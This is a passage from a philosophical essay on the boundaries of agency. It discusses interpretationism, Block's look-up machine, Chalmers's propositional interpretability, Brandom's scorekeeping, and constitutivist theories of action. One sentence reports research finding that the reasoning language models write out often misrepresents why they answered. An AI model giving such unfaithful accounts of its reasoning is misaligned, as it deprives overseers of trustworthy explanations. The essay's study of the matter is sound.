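Interpretability may not settle who is acting when equally good interpretations disagree. One observer might explain a firm's conduct by the firm's goals, and another by the separate ambitions of its directors. If both explanations worked equally well, there might be no fact about whether the firm was an agent in addition to its directors. The definition of a real pattern doesn't rule this out. The philosopher of science James McAllister notes that empirical data exhibit many patterns, and he has pressed scientists and philosophers to say which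 are evidence of something in the world. Compression alone gives no reason to prefer one of two descriptions that are equally short and accurate.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Interpretationists can easily exclude the triangle in Heider and Simmel's film, but the machine Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) is much harder to exclude.

Block considers every conversation that people could type in an hour, a vast but finite number. A huge team of programmers goes through them and keeps those in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They store these conversations in a machine. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next line. When you reply, it finds those that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

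For an hour, this machine can answer anything you type as sensibly as Aunt Bertha. You could interpret it as having her beliefs and wishes, and your interpretation would fit both what it said and what it would have said if you had typed something else. Block says it still has "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having thought or reason, so if he is right, the machine has no reasons of its own and is not an agent on the standard account. He adds that the example doesn't depend on typing. If an intelligent being's senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle store responses to all of them and put the result in a robot.

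Block's machine can serve as a counterexample even if nobody could build it. He estimates that an hour's conversation might involve a hundred sentences, with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful possibilities for each. That gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a possible counterexample is enough for that. The same is true of any claim about what counts as an agent across all possible cases.

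Interpretationists could insist that the machine is an agent, but few would want to. They could also say that the reasons behind each reply belong to the programmers who chose it, so we have been interpreting the wrong thing. That fits Block's comparison of the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. But Block notes that the machine would be no cleverer if it had come together by cosmic accident, without programmers. The replies would then be as easy to interpret as before, but the reasons behind them would belong to nobody.

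Dennett preferred to add a condition on how the system works internally. According to Block, he proposed that an intelligent system must produce its sensible replies without an explosive search, one whose demands multiply with every step. The look-up machine fails this condition because its list grows in this way as conversations get longer.

Block replies that people might fail the condition if it requires a system to avoid explosive methods altogether, since human brains may use methods that would become unmanageable on longer problems. If a system only has to delay the explosion for long enough, some version of the look-up machine might pass. He also thinks that the condition is designed to exclude one counterexample, and that others will satisfy it. His example is a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It needn't search explosively,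 but he doubts that it would be thinking your thoughts. He concedes that he hasn't fully argued for this, and the case is much less clear than the toaster.

Conditions on inner structure need not limit agency to beings like us. Block imagines Martians who behave as people do but whose minds work quite differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He requires only that behaviour not come from certain processes, such as looking up stored replies. Still, any such condition changes interpretationism, because two systems could be equally easy to interpret from the outside when only one is an agent. A version like Lewis's can allow for this, because his interpreter may look inside the system. But she still needs a principle for deciding what to look for, and ordinary interpretation doesn't supply one, since people attribute reasons to each other without knowing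 how brains work.

### Looking inside

Perhaps we wouldn't need to interpret a system if we could see everything inside it. Researchers can inspect the calculations in an artificial system far more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a brain, and mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what such systems do by their internal workings. Chalmers asks what it would take to attribute beliefs and desires to a system based on those workings, a project he calls propositional interpretability. His long-term goal is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment that moving the queen to f8 will probably win, then the goal of making that move.

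A list of the concepts active in a system would not be enough to determine what it believes or wants. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Even a complete thought such as "there is a war" could be something it believes, wants, or is supposing for the sake of argument.

Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. The probes could detect, for example, a black piece on a particular square. When the researchers altered the activity so that it corresponded to a white piece there, the network made moves that suited a white piece. This is good evidence that the network represents the board. But the researchers needed to know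 the true position to train the probes, and Chalmers points out that it is not obvious how to use this method to find goals.

Researchers also can't simply rely on the reasoning that a language model writes out. Chalmers cites work showing that this reasoning often misrepresents why the model gave its answer.

Even with better instruments, we would still need to say what makes an internal state a belief that it is raining. Chalmers finds two main ideas in existing theories. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, and the other is that it represents whatever it leads the system to act on. These ideas can conflict. Suppose a state occurs only when cats are nearby but makes the system do what would be appropriate for dogs. It represents cats on the first idea and dogs on the second, and more measurements of the state would not settle which idea is right.

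So mechanisms are further evidence for an interpretation but don't replace it. This doesn't yet establish interpretationism, which Chalmers lists as only one of several theories of content. If a state represents cats because cats cause it, we can discover what it represents by studying its causes, without a principle of charity. Interpretationism gets more support from his claim that it is plausibly part of the nature of belief and desire that a system will do what it believes will bring about what it desires. That is close to Davidson's assumption of rationality, and it would constrain how we interpret a thought log as much as how we interpret a stranger in conversation.

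Philosophers have begun to apply these theories to language models. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation. They examine dispositions to act separately, because a system could represent a great deal without tending to act on it.

Block's argument doesn't rule out that these models are agents. None of them could store 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, so a model that talks sensibly for an hour on any subject must be doing something other than looking up whole replies. That doesn't show that it has reasons, since Block himself suggested that a machine might imitate an ordinary, easily distracted talker with a smaller store of replies and a set of tricks.

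Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the view that language models are like printing presses, which pass on what people have written but create no content of their own. They partly defend this view, arguing that even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from the human writing behind it. They think the view has more difficulty when a model makes up a new name for a new thing, because no earlier writer used that name for it. If the model has beliefs and intentions, how the name refers is easy to explain, since the model can intend it to refer to that thing. An interpretationist may credit the model with such an intention if doing so explains its behaviour well.

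By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them. They think language models cannot plausibly have those intentions, so their outputs mean nothing. An interpretationist could accept that meaning requires intentions and still reject the conclusion. She would ask how well the model's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it has those intentions, and whether its inner workings rule them out.

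## Who counts as an interpreter?

Davidson, Lewis and Dennett all explain what it is to have beliefs and desires by describing how an interpreter would attribute them. They didn't need to say much about the interpreter, because most of their examples were of people interpreting people. But interpreting is something that agents do. An interpreter gathers evidence, forms hypotheses about what someone wants, and drops the ones that fail. If agents are the things in which an interpreter could find reasons, we can't say which things are agents until we know which things could be interpreters, and interpreters are agents too.

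### Borrowed intentionality

The philosopher Robert Brandom raised this problem in his 1994 book *Making It Explicit* in terms of intentionality, the feature of a mental state that makes it about something, as a belief may be about rain. David Roden's *On Reason and Spectral Machines* explains that Brandom agrees with Dennett that we talk about beliefs and desires to make behaviour intelligible by giving reasons for it. But Brandom objects that Dennett explains only attributed intentionality, the kind a thing has when someone interprets it. Attributing a belief is also an intentional act, and Dennett doesn't say what it takes to perform one.

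Brandom thinks that a frog catching flies, or a robot finding its way through a maze, has only derived intentionality. Its states are about flies or exits because interpreters treat them that way, much as ink marks mean something because people read them. But suppose the frog has beliefs only because a zoologist interprets it as having them, and the zoologist has hers only because a colleague interprets her. The colleague then needs an interpreter, and so on without end. If everyone's intentionality were derived in this way, it would have no source. Brandom concludes that some beings must have original intentionality, which doesn't depend on an outside interpreter.

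Dennett would probably deny that the frog gets its agency from an interpreter, since he thinks the pattern in its behaviour is there whether or not a zoologist is watching. But if a pattern has to be recognisable, some possible observer must be able to recognise it, and Brandom asks what it takes to be such an observer.

In *Interpretivism*, Alex Byrne discusses another regress that interpreters can face, which he thinks we can avoid. Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars that stores what a typical person would do in any situation. Peacocke held that this body has no beliefs and is only a puppet. If that verdict depends on the intentions of the Martians who run the computer, an interpreter has to find out whether the Martians can think. They might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians. Byrne replies that the story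 doesn't need the Martians. He thinks our verdict on the body's mental life ought to be the same if the computer were small enough to fit in its skull. Brandom's regress is harder to stop this way, because on the view Brandom is criticising, interpreters give the frog its beliefs.

### Keeping score

Brandom's solution is to look for original intentionality in a community whose members interpret one another. They do this by keeping track of what each speaker is committed to and what each is entitled to say or do.

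Roden illustrates this with an example in which you see a masked figure in a red costume climbing a skyscraper and say that Spiderman is climbing the building. What you have seen entitles you to make this claim, and making it commits you to whatever follows from it, such as that someone is climbing the building. If you don't know that Spiderman is Peter Parker, you aren't entitled to say that Peter Parker is climbing the building until someone reliable tells you who Spiderman is. A listener who understands you keeps score of your commitments and entitlements as the conversation goes on, and you do the same for her.

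Some commitments concern action. If you say you will fetch a ladder, others can hold you to it. On Brandom's account, believing and intending are positions in this social game, so he doesn't need to assume there are sentences in the head. The game also seems to remove the need for an outside interpreter, since every player interprets the others.

Brandom still has to explain what makes it true that the players are keeping one score rather than another. He denies that the rules of the game exist independently of the players, because he thinks norms are in some sense our own creations. He also denies that players must have the rules explicitly in mind. If following a rule always meant consulting a statement of it, a player would need another rule for applying that statement correctly, and so on without end. So he says that the most basic rules are implicit in what people do. But what people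 do is consistent with too many different rules to settle which score they are keeping.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke made this difficulty famous in his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a girl has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke defines an operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are smaller than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Her answers so far fit quus as well as they fit plus, even though it seems obvious that she has been following the rule for addition.

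We could test her by asking for 57 and 1. If she says 58, she is not following quus. But she could still be following what Roden calls "wuss", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are smaller than 58 and gives 5 otherwise.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus | Wuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 | 58 |
| 58 and 1 | 59 | 5 | 5 |

Asking her to add 58 and 1 would test whether she is following wuss, but there is always another rule that agrees with plus on every sum she has done and differs on one she hasn't.

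A natural response is that her rule also depends on what she would say. If she would answer 58 to the first question, 59 to the next, and so on for ever, she means plus. Brandom follows Kripke in rejecting this response, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose the girl forgets to carry when she is tired, and says that 28 plus 15 is 33. If her rule is whatever she is disposed to answer, then 33 is correct by that rule and she has not made a mistake. But we would rather say that she is adding badly than that she is following some other rule perfectly.

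John Heil and C. B. Martin suggest a way round this objection. Something can have a disposition without displaying it, just as a fragile vase doesn't break if it is wrapped in padding. The girl might be disposed to add correctly even if tiredness stops her from doing so. If this works, two people could be disposed to follow different rules and still give the same answers, because something interferes with one of them. Anandi Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, also thinks that Brandom dismisses dispositions too quickly. But since Brandom does dismiss them, he can't use them to explain his own scorekeepers.

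### The ticket-taker

Brandom wants to explain how creatures without language or concepts could have become scorekeepers, so he can't assume that the earliest scorekeepers had thoughts about rules. In one of his simple models, a ticket-taker at a door gives a ticket holder the right to enter by treating the ticket as giving that right. Brandom thinks this requires only a reliable disposition to respond differently to people with and without tickets. In another model, early hominids enforce their norms by beating each other with sticks.

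Roden objects that the ticket-taker faces the same problem as the girl. When he opens the door to someone with a ticket, his action fits the rule that ticket-holders may enter. It also fits the rule that anyone may enter, and the rule that only ticket-holders born within five miles may enter. If he opened the door by mistake, it even fits the rule that nobody may enter.

Watching him for longer might not help. If he turns away a man without a ticket, we could still say that the rule lets anyone enter and that he was wrong to refuse this time. Brandom insists that a rule must leave room for mistakes, so we can reconcile almost any rule with almost any record of behaviour by calling the cases that don't fit mistakes.

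In practice we would choose the rule that makes the ticket-taker's behaviour simplest, or the one that attributes the fewest errors to him. This is good advice for an interpreter, and Davidson and Dennett both offer something similar. But Brandom was trying to explain what makes someone an interpreter in the first place.

It is also unclear whether the ticket-taker follows any rule at all, as well as which one. Brown and Jones disagreed about Ella's reasons but agreed that she had some, whereas the ticket-taker may have none. A turnstile also responds differently to people with and without tickets, but few would say that it considers anyone entitled to enter. If Brandom's ticket-taker has only reliable responses, Brandom needs to explain why the ticket-taker is following a rule.

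Hattiangadi makes a similar objection using two members of an imaginary community that has no concepts. John points at something and makes the sounds "that's red". Emma is now disposed to punish him in some circumstances, and later she does. She might be punishing him for breaking a commitment to say that the thing was not blue, or a commitment to say that it was not "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue if not. Emma's response doesn't settle which commitment he broke. If she has a thought that does, she already has the concepts that Brandom was trying to explain, and we can ask what makes her apply them correctly. If she has only dispositions, they are not enough, by Brandom's own arguments.

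Perhaps *we* could settle which of the two commitments Emma is enforcing by interpreting her. Hattiangadi replies that this reverses the order of Brandom's explanation. An anthropologist visiting a distant people may have to apply her own standards to make sense of them. But Brandom introduced his hominids to show how norms could exist before anyone was able to describe them, so the hominids' norms can't depend on our descriptions.

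She also considers the comparison with money. A coin is money because people treat it as money. This is circular but harmless, since people's beliefs and intentions explain what treating it as money involves. Brandom can't explain beliefs and intentions this way without already assuming some.

### Mutual expectations

Joseph Heath, in *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, calls the first chapter of Brandom's book one of its least satisfactory parts and has tried to improve on it. He starts with two individuals who each act expecting a certain response from the other and are ready to punish a response that disappoints. Over time they settle into a pattern. Heath thinks this pattern is a norm and not merely a habit, because each expects the other to keep to it. It also gives them something like the idea of a mistake, which is a move that goes against the other's expectations.

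Roden accepts that this might work if both individuals can already expect things. But an expectation is an attitude with content, which is what Brandom set out to explain. If we remove the expectations, we are left with two systems that adjust to each other until they match, as two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam can do without expecting anything.

In *Implicit Norms*, Salis (2019) draws on Heath to defend Brandom. He thinks Hattiangadi is wrong to treat punishment as a purely physical event, like a blow with a stick. A community can also punish someone by changing what he is entitled to do, for example by barring him from a weekly festival. Salis doesn't think Brandom has to explain such punishments without appealing to norms. Anyone who takes part in the practice already knows what Emma punished John for, and the question seems unanswerable only to someone outside the practice.

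This may be right about our own practices. English speakers know what they mean by "not blue" without having to refute every rival rule first. But it helps much less in deciding which possible beings are interpreters, because we would be outsiders to most of their practices. If only participants can tell whether a group is keeping score, we can't use scorekeeping as a test for groups we can't join.

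In *Non-Conceptually Contentful Attitudes in Interpretation*, Daniel Laurier proposes, as a compromise, that the basic scorekeeping attitudes are about things but do not involve concepts. Emma's attitude could then be about what John did even if she had no concept of red or of a rule. Laurier argues that this is consistent with Brandom's view that intentionality without concepts is merely derived. But derived intentionality needs a source, and it is hard to see what that source could be if Emma's community has only these attitudes so far.

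When Brandom's account runs into trouble, the obvious repair is to appeal to what some actual or ideal interpreter would say about the community, the idea he criticised in Dennett. Roden therefore thinks, more broadly, that interpretability in principle is "ill defined" until we know what is doing the interpreting. He claims that interpretationism explains having a mind by appealing to the techniques we happen to use for reading minds, and that we don't know which features of those techniques, if any, all interpreters would share. He doesn't claim that interpretationism is false.

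Brandom's failure alone would not establish Roden's claim, since someone else might give a better account of interpreters. But we can test the claim by trying to say more precisely who the interpreter is.

### Interpretable by whom?

"Interpretable" could mean interpretable by humans as they are. We know such interpreters exist, which is an advantage, but this definition makes agency depend on human limitations that seem to have nothing to do with it. If a creature took a thousand years to reach for something, people who lived for seventy years would mistake it for part of the landscape, while people who lived for a million years might see the same creature reach, miss, and try again.

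Humans also interpret in different ways. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, cites recent work by philosophers and psychologists suggesting that people follow many different norms when they attribute beliefs. An interpretationist who defers to human practice would have to choose among these norms or let the answer vary with them.

"Interpretable" could instead mean interpretable by an ideal interpreter. Byrne describes two candidates, both idealised humans. He finds the first in Dennett and calls her the Homely Interpreter. She uses our everyday methods but never misapplies them. She has unlimited concentration and makes no mistakes about the facts, except for what people think and want, which she has to work out. The second is Davidson's radical interpreter, who begins with much sparser evidence. Given enough time, either might notice the slow creature.

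It is harder to decide what else to idealise. We can improve the interpreter's memory and eyesight without assuming anything about agency. But suppose a being wants something that no human could see any point in wanting. If the interpreter has a human sense of what is worth wanting, she may miss the being's goals, and we will then have excluded it for being unlike us. If we improve her understanding until she recognises every agent, we are defining her by the class of agents and can't then use her to define that class. Byrne follows the philosopher Crispin Wright in ruling this out, because the theory becomes trivially true if the interpreter has "whatever it takes" to be right by definition.

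Finally, "interpretable" could mean interpretable by any possible interpreter. This doesn't favour humans, but it may make everything interpretable. Some possible being might see a falling stone as acting for reasons, and there is a proof that, on a permissive enough definition, any behaviour fits some goal. Requiring the interpretation to be correct would take a standard of correctness that didn't come from any particular interpreter. We could instead require it to be shorter than a description without goals, as Dennett's account of real patterns suggests, but the length of a description depends partly on the language. Beings with one short word for "wants to reach the ground" and no word for "falls" might find it simpler to say that the stone has a desire.

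Listing the possible interpreters is also a problem. Every interpreter is an agent, so we would first need to know a good deal about which possible beings are agents.

### If people had been different

Interpretationists who appeal to an idealised human also have to say whether they mean humans as they actually are or as they might have been, because the choice affects what counts as an agent in other possible worlds.

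In another possible world, the rivers are exactly like ours, but people evolved to see purposes in them. Even the most careful and best-informed of these people would interpret a river as trying to reach the sea. If being an agent means being interpretable by the people of one's own world, those rivers are agents and ours are not. Similarly, dogs would not be agents in a world where people could not interpret their behavior. In a world with spiders but no people, there would be nobody to set the standard for whether spiders are agents.

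Byrne describes a way to avoid such results in the case of morality. Suppose an act is good exactly when an ideally impartial human would judge it good, and "human" here refers to humans as they actually are. If people had all come to approve of cruelty, their judgements would have been different but cruelty would still have been bad. An interpretationist can say the same about agency. If we apply the standards of actual humans to every possible world, the rivers are never agents. The dogs are agents even where nobody understands them, and so are the spiders in the world without people, provided they are agents in the actual world.

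If we fix the standard for agency to actual human interpreters, a change in the observers would no longer change which things are agents. But people who see purposes in rivers could also fix the standard to themselves, and they would then say that rivers are agents in every world, including ours. Each group would be using "agent" for its own concept, so they would not be contradicting us. Nor would they be making a mistake that we have avoided. Fixing the standard keeps the boundary in the same place across worlds, but it doesn't justify putting the boundary there, and any vagueness in the human standard remains.

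### Is the circle a problem?

Byrne thinks that the best version of interpretationism was never meant to define belief in more basic terms. He classifies it as a claim that belief is judgement-dependent. A concept is judgement-dependent if we can know, without investigating particular cases, that it applies to exactly the things to which our best judgements would apply it. For belief, his first formulation is roughly this:

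*x* believes that *p* if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute to *x* the belief that *p*.

Belief appears on both sides of the formula, because attributing a belief to someone means believing something about her. This would defeat an attempt to explain belief in other terms. But Byrne points out that the formula means only that the two sides always go together, not that either is more fundamental.

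The claim still implies that no one has beliefs that an ideal interpreter would fail to discover. Byrne also argues that if this interpreter would interpret two people differently only when they or their surroundings differed physically, then people can't differ in their beliefs without such a difference.

Lewis avoids the circle more completely. Byrne doesn't count him as an interpretationist in this sense, because Lewis used his interpreter only as a dramatic device. His theory can be stated without her, using only its principles, such as his version of charity. That removes the question of who is interpreting, but leaves the question of why those principles apply to every possible mind. If they apply because humans use them, the boundary of agency still depends on human practice, but it doesn't if they follow from what it is to be an agent.

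Others think interpretationists face a dilemma about error. Either interpretationists idealise the interpreter so much that she has no connection with the people who actually interpret each other, or they let actual judgements determine what people believe, in which case those judgements can never be wrong. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, credits the dilemma to Byrne and to Krzysztof Poslajko, who recently revived it.

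Curry avoids both options by making beliefs depend on people's models instead of their judgements. A model is a working idea of what someone with a certain belief is like. In his example, George wants to impress his new boss, Nadia, so he refuses meat in front of her and denounces factory farming. Nadia concludes that he thinks eating meat is wrong. Her model of that belief includes avoiding meat in private and meaning what one says about farms. George does neither, so he doesn't fit her model, and her judgement is false by her own standard.

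This account handles everyday mistakes well. Curry can also explain how believers could have existed before interpreters. He says that when we picture early humans as having beliefs, they have them relative to our models. If we set our models aside, we can just as easily picture those humans as having only dispositions, which became beliefs once people began to interpret each other.

But Curry's theory probably won't provide a single boundary for agency. He holds that a believer must fit a model that some actual interpreter has, not just one that someone could have had. He also thinks that models vary between cultures and perhaps between individuals. A very strange being may then have beliefs relative to Nadia's models but not relative to George's. If it fits nobody's models, it has no beliefs, however complicated its behaviour.

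Salis notes that Heath and the philosopher Matthias Kiesselbach deny that the circle in Brandom's account is vicious. A simple case helps show how much we can learn from a circular account. Suppose that a thing is an agent exactly when some agent can interpret it. Suppose also that humans can interpret humans and Martians can interpret Martians, but neither can interpret the other, and nobody can interpret stones.

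Under the rule, stones are never agents, because nobody can interpret them. But the rule allows four ways to classify humans and Martians: both are agents, only humans are, only Martians are, or neither is. If nothing is an agent, for instance, then no agent can interpret anything, so the rule still holds.

We could reasonably add that humans are agents, but the rule would still not settle whether Martians are. To get a definite answer, we could start with humans, add everything that humans can interpret, then everything that those beings can interpret, and so on. This definition is no more circular than defining your ancestors as your parents, their parents, and so on. It could also include beings that no human can interpret, as long as a chain of interpreters connects them to us. But no chain connects humans and Martians in either direction, so starting with either group excludes the other.

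## Must every possible agent reason the way persons do?

Humans and Martians who could not interpret each other might still agree on what it takes to be an agent. If agency required language, for example, each group could look for signs of language in the other without understanding a word. Many philosophers have thought that we can discover such requirements by reflecting on our own agency, before we meet any other kind. If they are right, we can already locate at least part of the boundary of agency.

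### From one agent to all agents

Roden sets out the reasoning behind this hope in order to attack it. He applies it to posthumans, by which he means descendants of humans that some technology has made nonhuman. He counts machines as descendants, as well as biological offspring. Bounded posthumanism is the view that any posthuman agent would have to meet the conditions of human agency. Roden gives the argument for it roughly as follows:

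1. There are certain conditions on thought and action that all agents meet.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that all agents meet them.
3. Humans know that they are agents.
4. So humans can correctly infer that all agents meet these conditions.
5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.
6. So humans can correctly infer that posthumans would meet these conditions.

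The same argument would work for Martians or any other possible agents. Hardly anyone would deny that humans know they are agents. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) stipulates that posthumans are agents so that a discarded mobile phone doesn't count as posthuman just because it no longer serves a human purpose. The claim that all agents meet certain conditions is true but useless if the only condition is being able to act. If agents must also speak a language or belong to a community, the claim is controversial, but it at least rules something out.

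The argument is weakest where it moves from knowing that one is an agent to knowing what every agent must be like. People in 1700 knew they were drinking water, but they couldn't infer from this that all water contains hydrogen. Someone who reflects on her own agency will notice that she has a body, gets tired, uses words and answers to other people, but reflection alone won't tell her which of these features every agent must have. A Martian philosopher who had always consulted its hive before acting might conclude, just as confidently, that all agents live in hives.

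A defender could reply that agency differs from water because agents may know what agency is from their own experience of acting. You can drink water with no idea what it is, but you can't intentionally make tea without some idea that you are making tea. But knowing about your own actions doesn't tell you what every other agent needs. The defender still has to show that some particular condition, such as having a language, follows from what it is to believe, want or act.

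### No belief without language

Davidson argued in his 1975 essay "Thought and Talk" that only creatures with language can have beliefs. As Roden reconstructs the argument, Davidson begins with the idea that to believe something is to hold it true. Holding something true requires understanding that it could be false, and so requires the concept of belief. Nobody can have this concept without using it, which means crediting others with true or false beliefs about the same things. Davidson thought that this in turn requires a language in which to express what the others believe. If Davidson is right, and acting for a reason requires a belief, then creatures without language never act for reasons.

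Davidson supported this with the example of a dog that, as we say, knows its master is home. Its master is Mr Smith, who is also the president of the bank. Does the dog know that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is? We could ask a speaker, but Davidson said that with a dog we have no real idea how to settle such questions, or even how to make sense of them.

The example shows that our sentences are too precise for whatever the dog has in mind, but the dog may still have something in mind. Similarly, a sketch map that doesn't show whether a church is the oldest in the county can still show, correctly or incorrectly, that the church is north of the river.

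The more important step in Davidson's argument is from *being* mistaken to *understanding* what a mistake is. A dog that waits at the door for a master who has left the country seems to have got something wrong, whether or not it has any idea of error. Davidson returned to this problem in "Rational Animals" (1982). If he believed he had a coin in his pocket and found none, he would be surprised, because he would notice a contrast between what he had believed and how things were. He thought belief requires awareness of this contrast. He admitted that he did not know how to show that communication was the only way to acquire this awareness, though he saw no other way.

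In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man who had severely impaired grammar after brain damage but could still pass tests of understanding other people's false beliefs. The case makes it harder to hold that someone needs sentences every time he thinks about what another person believes. Davidson could still say that the man got the concept of belief from language, since he had spoken normally before the damage.

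### Persons, rules and reasons

Daryl Wennemann's *Posthuman Personhood* starts from Kant's idea that agents can justify their actions with reasons and shared norms. On Wennemann's account, true agents are persons, who can think of themselves as members of a community. As Roden points out, this implies that posthuman agents would be social and probably linguistic, however strange their bodies and habits. But Frankfurt thought that some agents are not persons. Without an argument against this view, Wennemann has described one important kind of agent and merely stipulated that no other kind counts.

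The philosopher Ray Brassier offers an argument based on freedom. According to Roden's *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Brassier thinks that free actions have causes, and that a free being determines its own conduct by following rules that it can also represent and change. A thermostat keeps to its setting but cannot consider whether twenty degrees is too warm. The people in the house can, because they can put the rule into words and discuss it. Brassier follows the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in holding that intentional action depends on this ability to talk about talk.

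Roden replies with examples from music. Novice jazz musicians learn that certain chords lead to others, but he argues that this teaches them what listeners expect and that they needn't treat it as a rule. The notes B and F both occur in the chord G7, which leads to C, but they also occur in D flat 7, so a player can substitute one chord for the other and take the tune somewhere unexpected. The composer Palestrina made it a rule that a melody should follow a large leap with a step in the opposite direction. Studies by the musicologist David Huron suggest that if composers sometimes followed this rule on purpose, they must have broken it on purpose about as often. Listeners nevertheless seem to expect the step, and they are right about 70 per cent of the time. Roden concludes that improvisers are free without being governed by rules.

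This is a good objection to the idea that every free act involves acknowledging a rule. But jazz musicians can talk, and most practised with the rules before improvising without them. Brassier could say that language made them free agents in general, even if it does not direct each phrase they play. To refute that, Roden would need an example of a free being that had never had a language.

Reza Negarestani, another philosopher in this tradition, associates being human with sapience rather than with membership in a species. *The Labor of the Inhuman I* (2014) distinguishes sapience, which is rational, from sentience, which is biological. *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (2014) locates the meaning of "human" in practices of giving and asking for reasons. A machine that took part in these practices would presumably count as human.

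He therefore expects future minds to differ from ours in many ways. In *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, Negarestani defines artificial general intelligence as a hypothetical artificial agent, or system of agents, with at least all the capacities of a human agent. He argues that it must be able to do what human minds do, such as revise its aims, act on objective knowledge, negotiate and even plot, though its physical structure could be quite different. He calls this functional mirroring.

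Negarestani also warns against copying features that are accidents of human experience. His main example is time, which people experience as flowing from past to future. Many human languages have tenses that reflect this. He thinks that any agent like us needs some way to order its impressions, but that an agent with another kind of memory, or a language with different tenses, might order them very differently.

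He also uses this warning against philosophers who dismiss rationality as a merely human concern and try to imagine posthuman minds without it. He argues that we need rational criticism to find out which features of our thinking are accidental. If we give it up, we will unknowingly build those features into the supposedly alien minds we imagine. His 2018 book *Intelligence and Spirit* argues against antihumanism at much greater length. In a 2019 review, Le presents the book as a critique of the philosopher Nick Land, though it never mentions him by name.

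Negarestani is right that we must reason carefully to imagine a strange mind, but it doesn't follow that the mind itself must reason. Biologists need language to describe jellyfish that live without it. Negarestani's argument for functional mirroring also depends on defining the artificial agent as having at least all human capacities, which include the capacity to revise one's aims. This leaves open whether something could act with only some of those capacities, or with others that we lack. He objects that weaker notions of general intelligence are too diluted to classify anything, but an undemanding notion of agency still separates a spider from a dropped stone.

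### Agents and shmagents

Some philosophers look for the conditions of agency in the standards that actions have to meet. Christine Korsgaard compares action to a house. A house is partly defined by its function of sheltering people, so one that lets in the rain is bad by a standard that comes with being a house at all. Korsgaard calls such standards constitutive and thinks action has them too. On her view, you are not acting if your strongest impulse simply determines what you do. To act, you must choose your movement on a principle that you would also apply in similar cases. Korsgaard concludes that agents are bound by two of Kant's principles: to take the means to their ends, and to act only on principles that they could will as laws for everyone.

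In *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, Walden (2018) mentions two other proposals. David Velleman thinks that agents aim to understand themselves, and Paul Katsafanas thinks that they constantly seek challenges to overcome. This disagreement is awkward for anyone who hopes to find the conditions of agency by reflection, since all three philosophers are reflecting on the same kind of agent.

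They share the hope that some standards bind us simply because we are agents. In 2006, David Enoch raised what is now the best-known objection to this idea. Suppose Korsgaard is right about what agency requires. Someone could still answer that she is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aim or principle that agency requires. She performs "shmactions" rather than actions, and she asks why she should care about the difference.

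Velleman and Luca Ferrero reply that agency is inescapable. Asking whether agency is worth having means weighing reasons, which is itself something agents do, so you can't stop being an agent first, the way you can resign from a game of chess before asking whether chess is worth playing. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game does not give you a reason to play it well.

The important question for ethics is whether the standards of agency give anyone reasons, but to settle the extension of "agent" we need to ask whether shmagents are possible. If they are possible and count as agents, then the conditions they fail to meet are not conditions on all agents. If they are possible but do not count, the constitutivist has distinguished agents within a wider class of beings that pursue things, and we still have to ask where that class ends.

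The inescapability reply does not show that shmagents are impossible. Anyone who asks aloud whether everything must speak is speaking, but it doesn't follow that everything speaks. Likewise, a supposed shmagent who demands reasons may turn out to be an agent, but the reply does not apply to a being that pursues its ends without ever asking for reasons. Generalizing from our own case to every case is no safer here than it was in the argument about posthumans.

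Walden describes a similar complaint, that constitutivists equivocate. According to this complaint, they use a very general notion of agency to argue that nobody can escape it, then derive specific requirements from a narrower kind of agency that one could do without.

Elijah Millgram doubts that even human agency has fixed requirements. He compares theories of action to styles of computer programming. Programmers invented these styles to solve problems, and it would be silly to argue about which one every program must use. He thinks people, too, can change how they direct their lives. A person can retrain as an adventure travel agent or a helicopter gunner, and each job has its own standards and ways of thinking.

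Walden points out that this can't show that agency has no nature, because the ability to reprogram oneself would then be part of its nature. He proposes instead that agency is like art, whose boundaries are always open to dispute. Artists keep trying new things, and audiences accept or reject them. New ways of living also need other people's cooperation, since nobody can live as a French professor if no university or student will treat her as one. So not everything will count as agency, but Walden thinks its nature is indeterminate in a way that goes beyond having borderline cases.

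If Walden is right, agency lacks a determinate boundary even among humans. But the comparison with art seems to fail on this point, because people who saw the first abstract paintings could seriously wonder whether the paintings were art, while few people who hear of a strange new job wonder whether anyone doing it is an agent. Walden's argument is more convincing about how an agent can live than about what makes something an agent.

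### Breaking the laws of logic

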